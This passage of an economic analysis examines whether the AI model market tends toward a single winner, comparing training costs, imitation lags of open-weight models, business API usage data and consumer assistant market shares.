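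This rate alone doesn't make imitation cheap within months, since it takes 27 months to cut the cost to a tenth. The cost drop in Goldstein and Salib's main example also took longer than they suggest. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. They put the gap at a year, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and V3 in December 2024, 21 months later. By then, the halving rule would have cut $100 million to about $16 million.

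The $5 million figure also leaves out the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that other firms can now use DeepSeek's method without repeating the work. That is a good defence of imitation, but somebody still has to pay for the discoveries.

Imitators can save much more if they accept a slightly worse model. If errors fall as the 0.1 power of computation, a firm that uses a tenth as much computation makes about 26 percent more errors. Customers with difficult work would notice, while those who want short summaries might prefer the lower price.

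A more recent pair of models supports Goldstein and Salib's argument better than their own example does. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of ability and estimates the computation used to train some models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 and took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. Less than six months later, the Chinese firm Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148.2 with about an eleventh of the computation. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error. Epoch calls its computation estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even if it is three times too high, Kimi K2.5 needed only about a quarter as much computation as GPT-5.

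Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small beside the size of the market. They compare a rumoured $1 billion to train GPT-5 with running costs of perhaps $5 billion and expected revenue of over $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. This comparison seems to understate the cost of competing, because a firm that wants to stay in front has to pay for much more than one training run. Korinek and Vipra note that published estimates of training costs usually leave out trial runs. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the leading firms' large losses mainly to spending on research and growth. A new firm competing for first place would have to match that spending, while an imitator could avoid part of it.

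### How far behind the imitators are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the delay at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks the models can complete.

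The delay is longer for some kinds of work. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model is that far behind on tests of hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months where the questions were public and 8 to 10 months where they were private. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even by accident.

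These analyses also disagree about the trend. The study of 17 tests found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which relies on one index, shows it shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. A delay of three to ten months, depending on the task, fits the evidence better than any single figure. Even ten months behind, open models still compete, contrary to Narechania and Sitaraman's fears. After DeepSeek's success, Sitaraman acknowledged in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that a small firm had matched or beaten the American giants with far fewer resources.

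Fast imitation limits how long a leader can charge high prices, but it can also keep other firms from trying to lead. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion on a model and can charge a premium only until an imitation appears. To recover that cost, it has to earn $100 million a month from the premium if imitation takes ten months, and $250 million a month if it takes four. The higher figure is much easier to reach for a firm that already has many customers. Fast imitation could therefore leave a few large firms developing the leading models and many others selling cheaper imitations.

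In 2026, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counted four substantial providers of closed models and many more providers of open ones. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April scored from 155.1 to 159.4 on Epoch's index. Eight points on the index correspond to about four months of progress, so the fourth firm was about two months behind the first. Training costs may well keep most firms out of this group, but they had not reduced it to a single firm.

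The supply of free imitations isn't guaranteed, because somebody has to pay to train them. Korinek and Vipra observed that Meta could give away its Llama models partly because it made its money from advertising. Yet Epoch lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. Governments could also restrict open models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

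### Faster research and private models

The delay could grow through the intelligence feedback loop, in which a leading laboratory's own AI speeds up its work on the next model. By late 2024, AI was writing more than a quarter of Google's new code, and its role in research has grown since. Korinek and Vipra think the leader could pull further and further ahead, as long as each improvement isn't too much harder than the last.

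A lead of the same number of months can become more valuable if progress speeds up. Suppose a rival uses its own AI as well as the leader does and reaches every stage four months later. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every year, the leader's model can handle tasks about 26 percent longer than the rival's. If faster research shortens the doubling time to four months, the leader's tasks are twice as long, and with a doubling time of one month they are 16 times as long. The delays measured in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what will happen if progress becomes much faster.

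Rivals can catch up more easily when they can use the leader's model or read about how it works. Korinek and Vipra note that laboratories shared their research quite freely before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and became more secretive as competition grew. They suggest that governments could require firms to publish research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools, though they warn that this may conflict with safety.

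A firm can protect its lead further by keeping its strongest model for its own staff. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If a firm uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after the release, the true delay is nine months. Before the release, imitators can't study the model's answers or train on them.

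A model that a firm keeps private brings in no money from customers, who may go to a rival that sells something better than the firm's public product. To win a larger share of the AI market, the firm eventually has to release the model or use it to build something it can sell. It might instead use the model in another industry, such as drug development, but then its lead would not show up in its share of AI sales.

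The greatest risk is that a firm sells models just good enough to keep its customers while using a much stronger one to speed up its own research. This is probably a more plausible route to a single winner than any network effect in AI. The small gaps between public models suggest that no firm had gained such a lead by the spring of 2026, but a firm holding back its best model could look just as close to its rivals.

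### Telling training costs from network effects

Training costs limit how many firms can enter, but unlike a network effect, they don't give customers a reason to choose the larger of two firms with the same products and prices. The two explanations therefore predict different results when the market changes.

| Change | If training costs concentrate the market | If a network effect does |
|---|---|---|
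| An investor pays to train a newcomer's model | The newcomer can compete on equal terms | Customers still prefer the larger firm |
| Users of rival products can reach one another | Each firm still has to pay for training | The larger firm loses its advantage |
| The number of users grows but training costs don't | There is room for more firms | Under Metcalfe's law, the market is more likely to tip |

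A data feedback loop is easy to confuse with the advantage of a larger computing budget, because in both cases the largest firm may also have the best product and keep growing. Suppose one firm has 60 percent of users, its only rival has 40 percent, and both charge the same. The leader has 50 percent more revenue and can buy 50 percent more computation. If errors fall as the 0.1 power of computation, the leader's product makes about 4 percent fewer errors, which attracts more users and brings in more revenue. A data feedback loop with the same exponent would give the leader the same advantage. A researcher who had only user numbers and error rates could not tell whether that advantage came from users' data or from the computation their payments bought.

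A high HHI is equally ambiguous, since a market of four equal firms scores 2,500 even if customers don't care how many others use each firm's product. Forecasters who treat that score as a sign of tipping are mistaking a small number of firms for evidence that customers prefer products with more users.

The most useful test cases are firms that start with plenty of money but few users. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model made it the third-ranked laboratory on a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. xAI is an imperfect test because it could train on data from Musk's social network, X. But investors' money evidently made up for most of its lack of customers, whereas money alone would have helped a new telephone network much less if nobody's friends had joined it.

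## Competition for business customers

If the market for business customers were tipping toward one company, that company's share would keep rising, its customers would use no other provider, and a rival with a better product could not win them over. Researchers can look for all three signs because businesses that access models through an API pay for what they use, and there are public records of some of that use.

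### A marketplace for models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives a customer's software access to hundreds of models through one API, and it publishes how many tokens each model handles. A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which providers measure use and set prices. Azure, a cloud service that runs models for its customers, supplied records of individual firms' use from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft and a third for Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

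During 2025, the number of model creators that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85. The number of closed-model creators stayed at 10 from April onward, so all the later newcomers released open-weight models. The number of companies that host models for others grew faster, from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. These running totals can't fall, because they include firms that have since given up. But they fit the pattern that training costs would produce, in which a few firms sell closed models and many offer cheaper alternatives.

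### Changes of leader

Anthropic's models handled about half of all tokens on OpenRouter at their peak in early 2025. Google's share rose to just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI took the lead after it released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap programming model, in late August. Individual models gained and lost share even faster. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of all use, up from about 30 percent in September. None of them had been released as of February.

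Much of this turnover came from growth in the market, and there was little sign of customers leaving one provider for another. xAI subsidised its new model, which was free in the programming tool Roo Code, but use of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 continued on its earlier trend. A provider whose use stays level loses half its share when the market doubles, even if it keeps every customer. Still, a network effect should bring new business to the leader, and much of the new business on OpenRouter went to other providers.

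The lead in revenue on OpenRouter was much steadier than the lead in tokens. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its price. In the week of September 14, 2025, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million, Google's $831,000, OpenAI's $359,000 and xAI's $348,000. Anthropic had about 62 percent of the revenue of the ten largest providers, which put the HHI above 4,000. The company dominated revenue from May to September, while Google and xAI gained many tokens with cheaper models.

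A year later, token use and spending again favored different firms, though the firms involved had changed. In the week ending November 22, 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, and six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026). Two DeepSeek models ranked first and second. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, a Chinese-language article on the same figures, notes that in late November 2025 Grok ranked first and only one Chinese model was in the top nine. But customers still spent the most on Claude in most types of task. For writing code, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22 percent of spending, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10 percent.

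In early December, the new leader, a DeepSeek model, still ranked first in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, although its weekly token volume had just fallen by 28 percent.

### Falling prices and loyal customers

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that the price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years, a fall of only 3.5-fold in two years. The estimates probably differ so much because Demirer and colleagues held measured ability fixed, while the models in Du's cheap tier kept improving.

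Customers used the savings to buy better models, so the average price they paid on OpenRouter in 2025 stayed roughly constant. Among businesses that use the payment firm Ramp, however, the average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 about six months later, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced price cuts, and some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

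Competition is only one reason for the decline. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a new version of the study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. In passages quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they also credit more efficient hardware and models that need less computation. A monopolist might pass on some of those savings too. Open-weight models provide better evidence of competition, since at least ten hosts offered each of 14 such models in late 2025. Their hosts changed prices often, while closed models usually kept their launch price until a successor replaced them.

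Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of equal measured ability, but they accounted for a minority of use on OpenRouter in 2025. The introduction to the 2025 study puts their share consistently below 30 percent of tokens, but in its detailed figures the share rises from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then falls back to 25 percent by December. Nagle and Yue, who counted somewhat differently, put the average from May to September at 21 percent of tokens and only 4 percent of revenue. They calculated that average prices would fall by more than 70 percent if customers switched from closed models to open ones wherever an open model was both cheaper and better.

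In this market, a better product seems unable to win customers back. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) gives an example with two closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a programming test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Claude remained more popular on OpenRouter in the first weeks after Gemini's release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models hardly changed.

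Customers can be loyal for many reasons that don't involve other customers. Nagle and Yue mention switching costs, trust in a brand, distrust of foreign models and lack of information, but couldn't separate their effects. A model may also be better at a customer's own work than the tests suggest.

Many hosts of open-weight models sell exactly the same model. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a host cut its price by 1 percent, its use rose by only about 1.1 percent in the short run. Even that may overstate how much customers care about price, because OpenRouter's software often chooses the host for them. A model's popularity can't explain why so few customers move to a cheaper host of the same model, so slow switching is weak evidence of a network effect.

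### Different models for different work

No single model led in every type of work on OpenRouter. In late 2025 Google had the most popular model in just over half of the categories. Programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic's models until Grok Code Fast 1 appeared. Customers also wanted different levels of ability for different tasks. On an index where the best available model scored above 0.7, the average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help with search rankings and $0.17 for translation.

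These differences in taste leave room for several providers, as they do in the two-firm contest, but they can also hide concentration within each kind of work. On OpenRouter, the HHI was close to 8,000 for translation, about the same as in a market split 89 to 11 between two firms, and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. The index for OpenRouter as a whole was much lower because different firms led in different categories.

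These figures give some support to the forecast that each kind of work would have its own dominant firm. But a network effect is an unlikely cause in translation, where customers may simply have picked a cheap model that does the job. In programming, where the stakes were higher and customers paid more, they adopted new models quickly and the leader changed.

### Using more than one model

In the Azure records, the share of firms that multi-homed, using more than one model in a given month, rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. However, a single model accounted for over 90 percent of use at most of these firms. Demirer and colleagues concluded that these firms were mainly experimenting. If all firms were the same size and half of them devoted a tenth of their use to a second model, second models would account for only 5 percent of total use.

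A firm that already runs a second model can switch to it quickly if the first becomes expensive or falls behind, so one model's dominant share of a firm's requests doesn't imply that the firm is locked in. But a provider that receives a tenth of a customer's requests earns little from them, and the customer may drop that provider after a trial.

The Azure figures are also a poor guide to competition between providers, because they count models, and nearly all the widely used ones came from OpenAI. A firm counted as multi-homing if it used OpenAI's large model for contracts and its small one for email, but not if it used one OpenAI model on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud. The 2026 journal version relies on OpenRouter alone, and its abstract doesn't mention multi-homing.

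Fradkin found that popular apps on OpenRouter used models from several firms. In the programming tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. However, each user of an app might still stick to one model.

Payment records are more helpful because they distinguish between providers. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Kharazian suggested that different teams might prefer different tools, in which case the overlap would last, or that businesses might be trying a second provider before settling on one, in which case it would shrink.

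By October it had grown considerably. That month, 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, while 56.8 percent paid for any AI product at all, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The two providers' shares add up to 85.4 percent, so at least

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent

of businesses must have paid both. That is about half of all the businesses that bought any AI.

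Okta, which sells software for logging in to workplace applications, also found that most of its business customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. Okta benefits when companies need one login for many suppliers. It also counts Microsoft 365 as an AI platform, so a company with Microsoft's office software and ChatGPT counts as using two. Okta's figures and Ramp's count of paying firms don't measure how a company divides its work between providers.

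### Customers who want to switch

OpenRouter's main selling point is that it makes switching models easy, so it attracts customers who want to switch. Many are young firms that build apps. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent use in the 2025 study. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market for running language models.

They argue that this bias strengthens their finding. If even customers who like to experiment stay with expensive closed models, other customers probably do so more often. The same reasoning weakens the evidence from turnover, because leaders may change much less often among customers who never wanted a choice.

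A marketplace's data can also omit most of a customer's use. Suppose a company sends 95 percent of its requests directly to Anthropic and the rest through OpenRouter, where it tries a new model every month. OpenRouter's figures would show a customer switching models every month, although nearly all of its work stays with Anthropic.

Many customers seem to combine direct contracts with a marketplace. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June 2026 only 5.8 percent of businesses that spent money on AI used platforms that offer many firms' models. Of these, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median spending was $248 per employee that month, about 23 times the median for all businesses that bought AI. So the Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter may come from heavy users giving extra work to cheap models, which would take little business from the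 American providers.

### Which providers businesses pay

Ramp sells company cards and bill-payment software. It does not provide AI models and, as far as its reports indicate, does not invest in a company that does. According to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as a provider's customer if it paid that provider anything in a given month. The October 2025 figures below come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), and the April 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

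| Share of businesses that paid | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| August 2026 | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |

In Ramp's data, OpenAI had two and a half times as many business customers as Anthropic in October 2025, but it lost the lead within six months. In Okta's records, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts at almost the same time, in March 2026. Ramp's customers don't share the unusual willingness of OpenRouter's users to switch, so Ramp's data is much better evidence that a leader can be overtaken.

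The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out that the index covers mostly American companies and measures how many of them pay a provider, not how much they spend. A company that buys one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions.

Surveys of spending and use are less reliable because investors carried out two of the best-known ones, and in each, the top-ranked company was one the investor had backed. The venture-capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Its report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56 percent. AI CERTs' *Evolving LLM Market* reports that Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, gave Claude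 32 percent of use in mid-2025 and OpenAI 25 percent. The surveys covered different companies and used different questions, so the conflicting results don't prove bias, but neither survey can establish which company leads.

SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* reports on a March 2026 survey of about 500 people by Enterprise Technology Research. In the survey, 56 percent of organisations used OpenAI's models and planned to continue, compared with 48 percent for Anthropic's Claude and 40 percent for Google's Gemini. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic had shrunk from 41 percentage points to 8 in a year.

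### How strong a network effect could be

Anthropic's rise is strong evidence against a strong network effect, but a weaker one could have existed. The two-firm contest roughly illustrates the difference. Suppose each business could use only one provider, and a challenger started with one customer for every 2.5 of the leader's, as Anthropic had in October 2025.

Under Metcalfe's law, in a market three times the size at which tipping begins, the challenger would gain share only if more than 84 percent of customers would choose its product over that of an equally large rival. Under *N* log *N* with a β of 1.5, which is also enough to tip a market, the threshold would be 61 percent. Many programmers thought Claude was clearly better for their work, so it is easy to believe that 61 percent of customers would choose it, but harder to believe that 84 percent would. The actual threshold was probably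 lower because many businesses pay both firms.

Business customers may have gained something from OpenAI's popularity, but too little to protect its large lead from a rival with a product they wanted. Anthropic's lead could be just as fragile. It grew from 2.1 percentage points in April 2026 to 4.2 in October, but OpenAI's share was rising too. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, grew fastest in October, gaining 2.2 percentage points to reach 6.3 percent. Kharazian credits it with a popular programming product and an "immense compute advantage", which a company with enough money can buy without a large customer base.

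None of these studies directly measures how much more a business would pay for a more popular model of the same quality. That premium could grow if software firms start designing their products around one provider's models. Demirer and colleagues say in the 2026 journal version, as quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, that the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy" in most industries. A hospital that has rebuilt its records system around one model would find it much harder to switch than a programmer who can pick another model from a menu. Shared standards for connecting tools would make switching easier, but the hospital would still have to pay to test the new system and retrain staff.

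According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers in Ramp's data, and most of them are technology or finance firms backed by venture capital. Kharazian describes the cost of switching between the two firms' programming tools as "minimal" in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. If a few hundred of these buyers moved their work at the same time, the lead in revenue could change hands before the number of customers changed.

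## Competition among consumer assistants

Consumer assistants have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom pay nothing, whereas a few hundred companies could change which AI company leads in revenue from businesses. ChatGPT is clearly the most popular consumer assistant, but estimates of its share range from under half to more than four fifths, depending on what researchers count.

### 46 percent or 81 percent

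Sensor Tower (2026), which estimates app and website use, reported that ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50 percent for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of users, Google's Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent, according to Europa Press' *Claude de Anthropic y Gemini de Google logran que ChatGPT baje* (2026). Every other assistant had less than 5 percent. Yet the marketing agency Graphite estimated that in September 2026 ChatGPT had over 81 percent of sessions across six chatbots and no rival reached 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

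Both estimates could be right. Sensor Tower counts someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop only once, but it seems to count someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. Europa Press gives ChatGPT just over 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each number by that assistant's share gives about 2.4 billion, and the shares of all the assistants add up to 100 percent. The 2.4 billion must therefore be the sum of every assistant's users, which is larger than the number of people who use assistants. If the average user used 1.3 assistants, there would be about 1.8 billion users, and ChatGPT would reach about 60 percent of them.

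Graphite's method gives more weight to people who use an assistant often, and ChatGPT's users are unusually active. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, reports Sensor Tower's estimates that people spend about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. Multiplying these figures by each service's number of users gives ChatGPT 71 percent of the time spent on the three services, although it has 55 percent of their combined users. The Decoder reproduces a chart in which ChatGPT's mobile users averaged over 100 sessions a month and Gemini's about 50.

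Phones probably account for much of the remaining gap. According to Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, 83 percent of AI use takes place in apps, where sessions are counted differently from website visits. A website visit ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, while an app session covers only the time when the app is in use. Someone who checks an assistant six times in an hour could record six sessions in an app but one visit on a website. On websites alone, ChatGPT had about 53 percent of visits in May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Similarweb also supplied the data for Graphite's estimates, so the difference between 53 and 81 percent doesn't come from using different data suppliers.

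ChatGPT's share also depends on which services are counted, and Graphite's six don't include Meta AI or Microsoft's Copilot. Graphite counted sessions because it had no way to correct for people who use several assistants. It sells services that help companies appear in search results and AI answers, and it acknowledges that it benefits if AI use looks large. But that gives it more reason to exaggerate total AI use than ChatGPT's share of it.

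### How concentrated the market is

The HHI, the sum of the squared market shares, is very different under the two measures. By users, the three largest assistants contribute

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 3,026

The other assistants share 15.6 percent of users. Each has less than 5 percent, so together they add at most about 75 to the sum of squared shares, which is therefore between about 3,030 and 3,100. Measured by sessions, ChatGPT alone contributes 81², or 6,561, and its five rivals bring the total to at least 6,600.

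| Measure | ChatGPT's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 3,030 to 3,100 |
| Website visits, May 2026 | about 53% | about 3,700 |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | at least 6,600 |

All three figures are far above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines. The market has a leader, one large rival and one smaller rival when measured by users, but is close to having a single winner when measured by sessions.

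Sessions are probably the better measure for an advertiser, because an assistant that people open more often can show them more advertisements. User numbers are more helpful for judging whether a rival could catch up. Someone who opens Gemini once a week already has an account and knows how it works, so they could quickly move their ChatGPT sessions there.

### Whether concentration is falling

ChatGPT's share of users has fallen steadily. Digital Applied (2026) gives Sensor Tower's earlier figures as 65.3 percent in December 2024 and 52.8 percent in December 2025. ChatGPT alone contributed 4,264 points to the HHI in December 2024, so the index fell by more than 1,100 points over the next 17 months. Similarweb reports a steeper decline in ChatGPT's share of website visits, from about 76 percent in June 2025 to 53 percent in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Apptopia, another data firm,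 put ChatGPT's share of the app market at 69.1 percent in January 2025 and 45.3 percent a year later.

The trend in ChatGPT's share of sessions is less certain. Graphite put the share at 89 percent in late 2025, but that figure covered only five services and left out the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had 9 percent of sessions in September 2026, ChatGPT's share among the other five would still have been 89 percent. Claude and Gemini gained sessions over the year, so ChatGPT's share probably did fall somewhat.

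ChatGPT's share can fall without it losing customers. According to Similarweb, visits to its website stayed roughly flat while the market grew. Its share of users can also fall because people add a second assistant. Suppose 100 people all use ChatGPT, and 50 of them start using Gemini as well. ChatGPT's share of users falls from 100 percent to 67 percent, and the HHI falls from 10,000 to about 5,600, although nobody has stopped using ChatGPT. Gemini is still competing with ChatGPT in this example, because those 50 people can now compare the two products every day.

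Subscriptions are better evidence of what people will pay for. In January 2026, ChatGPT had eight times as many paying American subscribers as Claude and four times as many as Gemini, according to a16z, an investor in OpenAI. The firm's October report, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), showed that ChatGPT's lead over each had shrunk to about three to one, according to 赵's Chinese summary, *a16z深度报告：AI付费市场，已出现不需要登上大众流量榜的生意*. Among these three firms alone, the HHI for subscriptions fell from about 5,700 to 4,400. Some of Gemini's gain came from Google moving existing paying customers to its AI plans.

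More recent data suggest that ChatGPT's decline may not continue. Its sessions were flat from July 2025 to June 2026, then grew to a record 61 billion in September, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI had released new models and a product called ChatGPT Work in July. That summer, Zhao reports, Claude's daily desktop sessions fell, and in an American panel it gained fewer subscribers and lost more.

The HHI could also start to rise while ChatGPT's share keeps falling. EMARKETER's *Which AI Platforms Are Winning in 2026?* (2026) finds that ChatGPT and Gemini are widening their lead over other assistants in awareness, use and paid adoption. If they split the whole market equally, the index would be 5,000, well above its May 2026 level measured by users.

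### Using several assistants

Many AI users try more than one assistant. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 44 percent of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent Grok and 6 percent Claude. Among adults under 30, the shares for the seven chatbots in the survey add up to 148 percent, an average of about 1.5 chatbots per person, including those who have used none.

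Weekly figures are more useful than "ever use" figures, which can include people who open an assistant twice a year. a16z found that about 20 percent of the people who used ChatGPT's website in a given week also used Gemini that week, which is enough overlap to matter to a shop or app maker. If Gemini has 60 users for every 100 of ChatGPT's, as in Sensor Tower's estimates, and 20 people use both, a shop that works only with ChatGPT still reaches a third of Gemini's users, while one that works only with Gemini reaches a fifth of ChatGPT's. This gives OpenAI the stronger position in negotiating a fee with the shop.

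In August 2026, 4.5 percent of American consumers subscribed to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, up from 2.1 percent a year earlier. Zhao reports that only 13 percent of people who paid for one AI product also paid for another. Multi-homing therefore protects much less against concentration in revenue than in use. Consumers are also much less likely to pay for two products than the businesses in Ramp's data.

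### Why people stay or leave

American users showed in March 2026 how quickly they could switch assistants. OpenAI had agreed to work with the Department of War, and Anthropic had declined a partnership with it. According to Huang, people removed the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate in the week of March 9 to 15, and many appeared to move to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT then regained the lead, but by a much smaller margin than before.

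Claude's share of American users rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in the year to May. The March episode accounts for only part of this, since Claude was also gaining users in other countries. But the episode is a clear example of differences in taste, because people left the most popular assistant over its maker's politics. Leaving would have been much harder if the assistant had connected them to their friends.

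An assistant's memory gives people a reason to keep using it. After a year of conversations, it may have stored someone's job, allergies and preferred writing style. As with Hagiu and Wright's smart thermostat, this information improves the product for the existing user but not for the next customer. Suppose teaching a new assistant the same facts would take $40 worth of someone's time. If they expected to use the new assistant for a year, they would switch only if it was worth at least $3.33 a month more to them than the old one.

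Tools that import memories reduce the effort of switching. Anthropic and Google both introduced one in early 2026. The user pastes a ready-made request into the old assistant, which lists its stored memories, and then pastes the list into the new one. If this saves three quarters of the effort, the new assistant has to be worth only 83 cents a month more than the old one. A list of facts can't reproduce everything, such as the details of a long project, so switching probably still takes heavy users significant effort.

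*The Memory Wars* predicted that memory would help produce a single winner. That seems unlikely while the market is growing fast, because new users have no memories stored with any assistant. Memory also protects small assistants, since Claude's users have as much reason to stay as ChatGPT's. If growth slows, memory could preserve whatever market shares the firms have by then.

Habit works similarly but doesn't require any stored information. *The Battle for AI Isn’t About Models. It’s About Habits* (Webster, 2026) compares choosing an assistant to shopping on Amazon, where people do most but not all of their buying. This fits the data on users and sessions, since many people have a main assistant and occasionally open another. Allcott and colleagues' paid trial of Bing suggested that, for some Google users, a habit can be hard to break even if the other product is just as good.

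Price matters less for most consumers because they pay nothing. Europa Press reports that about 7 percent of ChatGPT's users pay, compared with 13 percent of Claude's. Free users can add a second assistant just by opening an account, and it is useful when they reach the first one's limit on free messages. A second subscription adds a monthly fee, which probably explains much of the difference between free and paid multi-homing.

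Among paying consumers, firms compete for a small group of heavy spenders. Zhao reports that the top 1 percent of paying consumers spend an average of $903 a month on AI and account for 19.5 percent of consumer spending on it. Claude's most expensive personal plan starts at $100 a month, and 7.3 percent of its paying consumers choose it, while 1.1 percent of ChatGPT's paying consumers choose a comparable plan. A firm can therefore earn a good income from a small share of users, as American Express does from business travellers.

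### Defaults on phones and in office software

A firm that already has a popular product can build its assistant into that product. Google has put Gemini into Android phones, its search engine and its office programs, and Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows and Office. People then come across the assistant without looking for it, and using it takes less effort than opening a rival's app.

Huang attributes Gemini's growth partly to its place on Android. Similarweb also credits Google's existing products and estimates that Gemini took most of the share of website visits that ChatGPT lost. If Android were the main cause, Gemini should have done especially well on phones, but in the United States its app grew more slowly than those of ChatGPT's other challengers. However, Gemini started from a larger base, which makes fast growth harder, and the app figures may miss people who open it through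 a button on the phone. Google had also improved Gemini considerably, so its growth doesn't reliably show how much being the default helps.

Copilot's record suggests that making an assistant the default in office software is better at getting people to try it than at making it their favourite. In Pew's survey, nearly three times as many Americans had used Copilot as had used Claude. But in Sensor Tower's worldwide estimates, Claude had 10.3 percent of users and Copilot was not among the top three. The comparison is rough, because Sensor Tower may not count people who use Copilot inside Word.

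User counts probably understate Google's position for the same reason. Its search engine now shows AI-written summaries for nearly four in ten American searches, and 95 percent of ChatGPT's users still use Google, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Someone who reads a summary may not need to ask an assistant, but doesn't count as a Gemini user.

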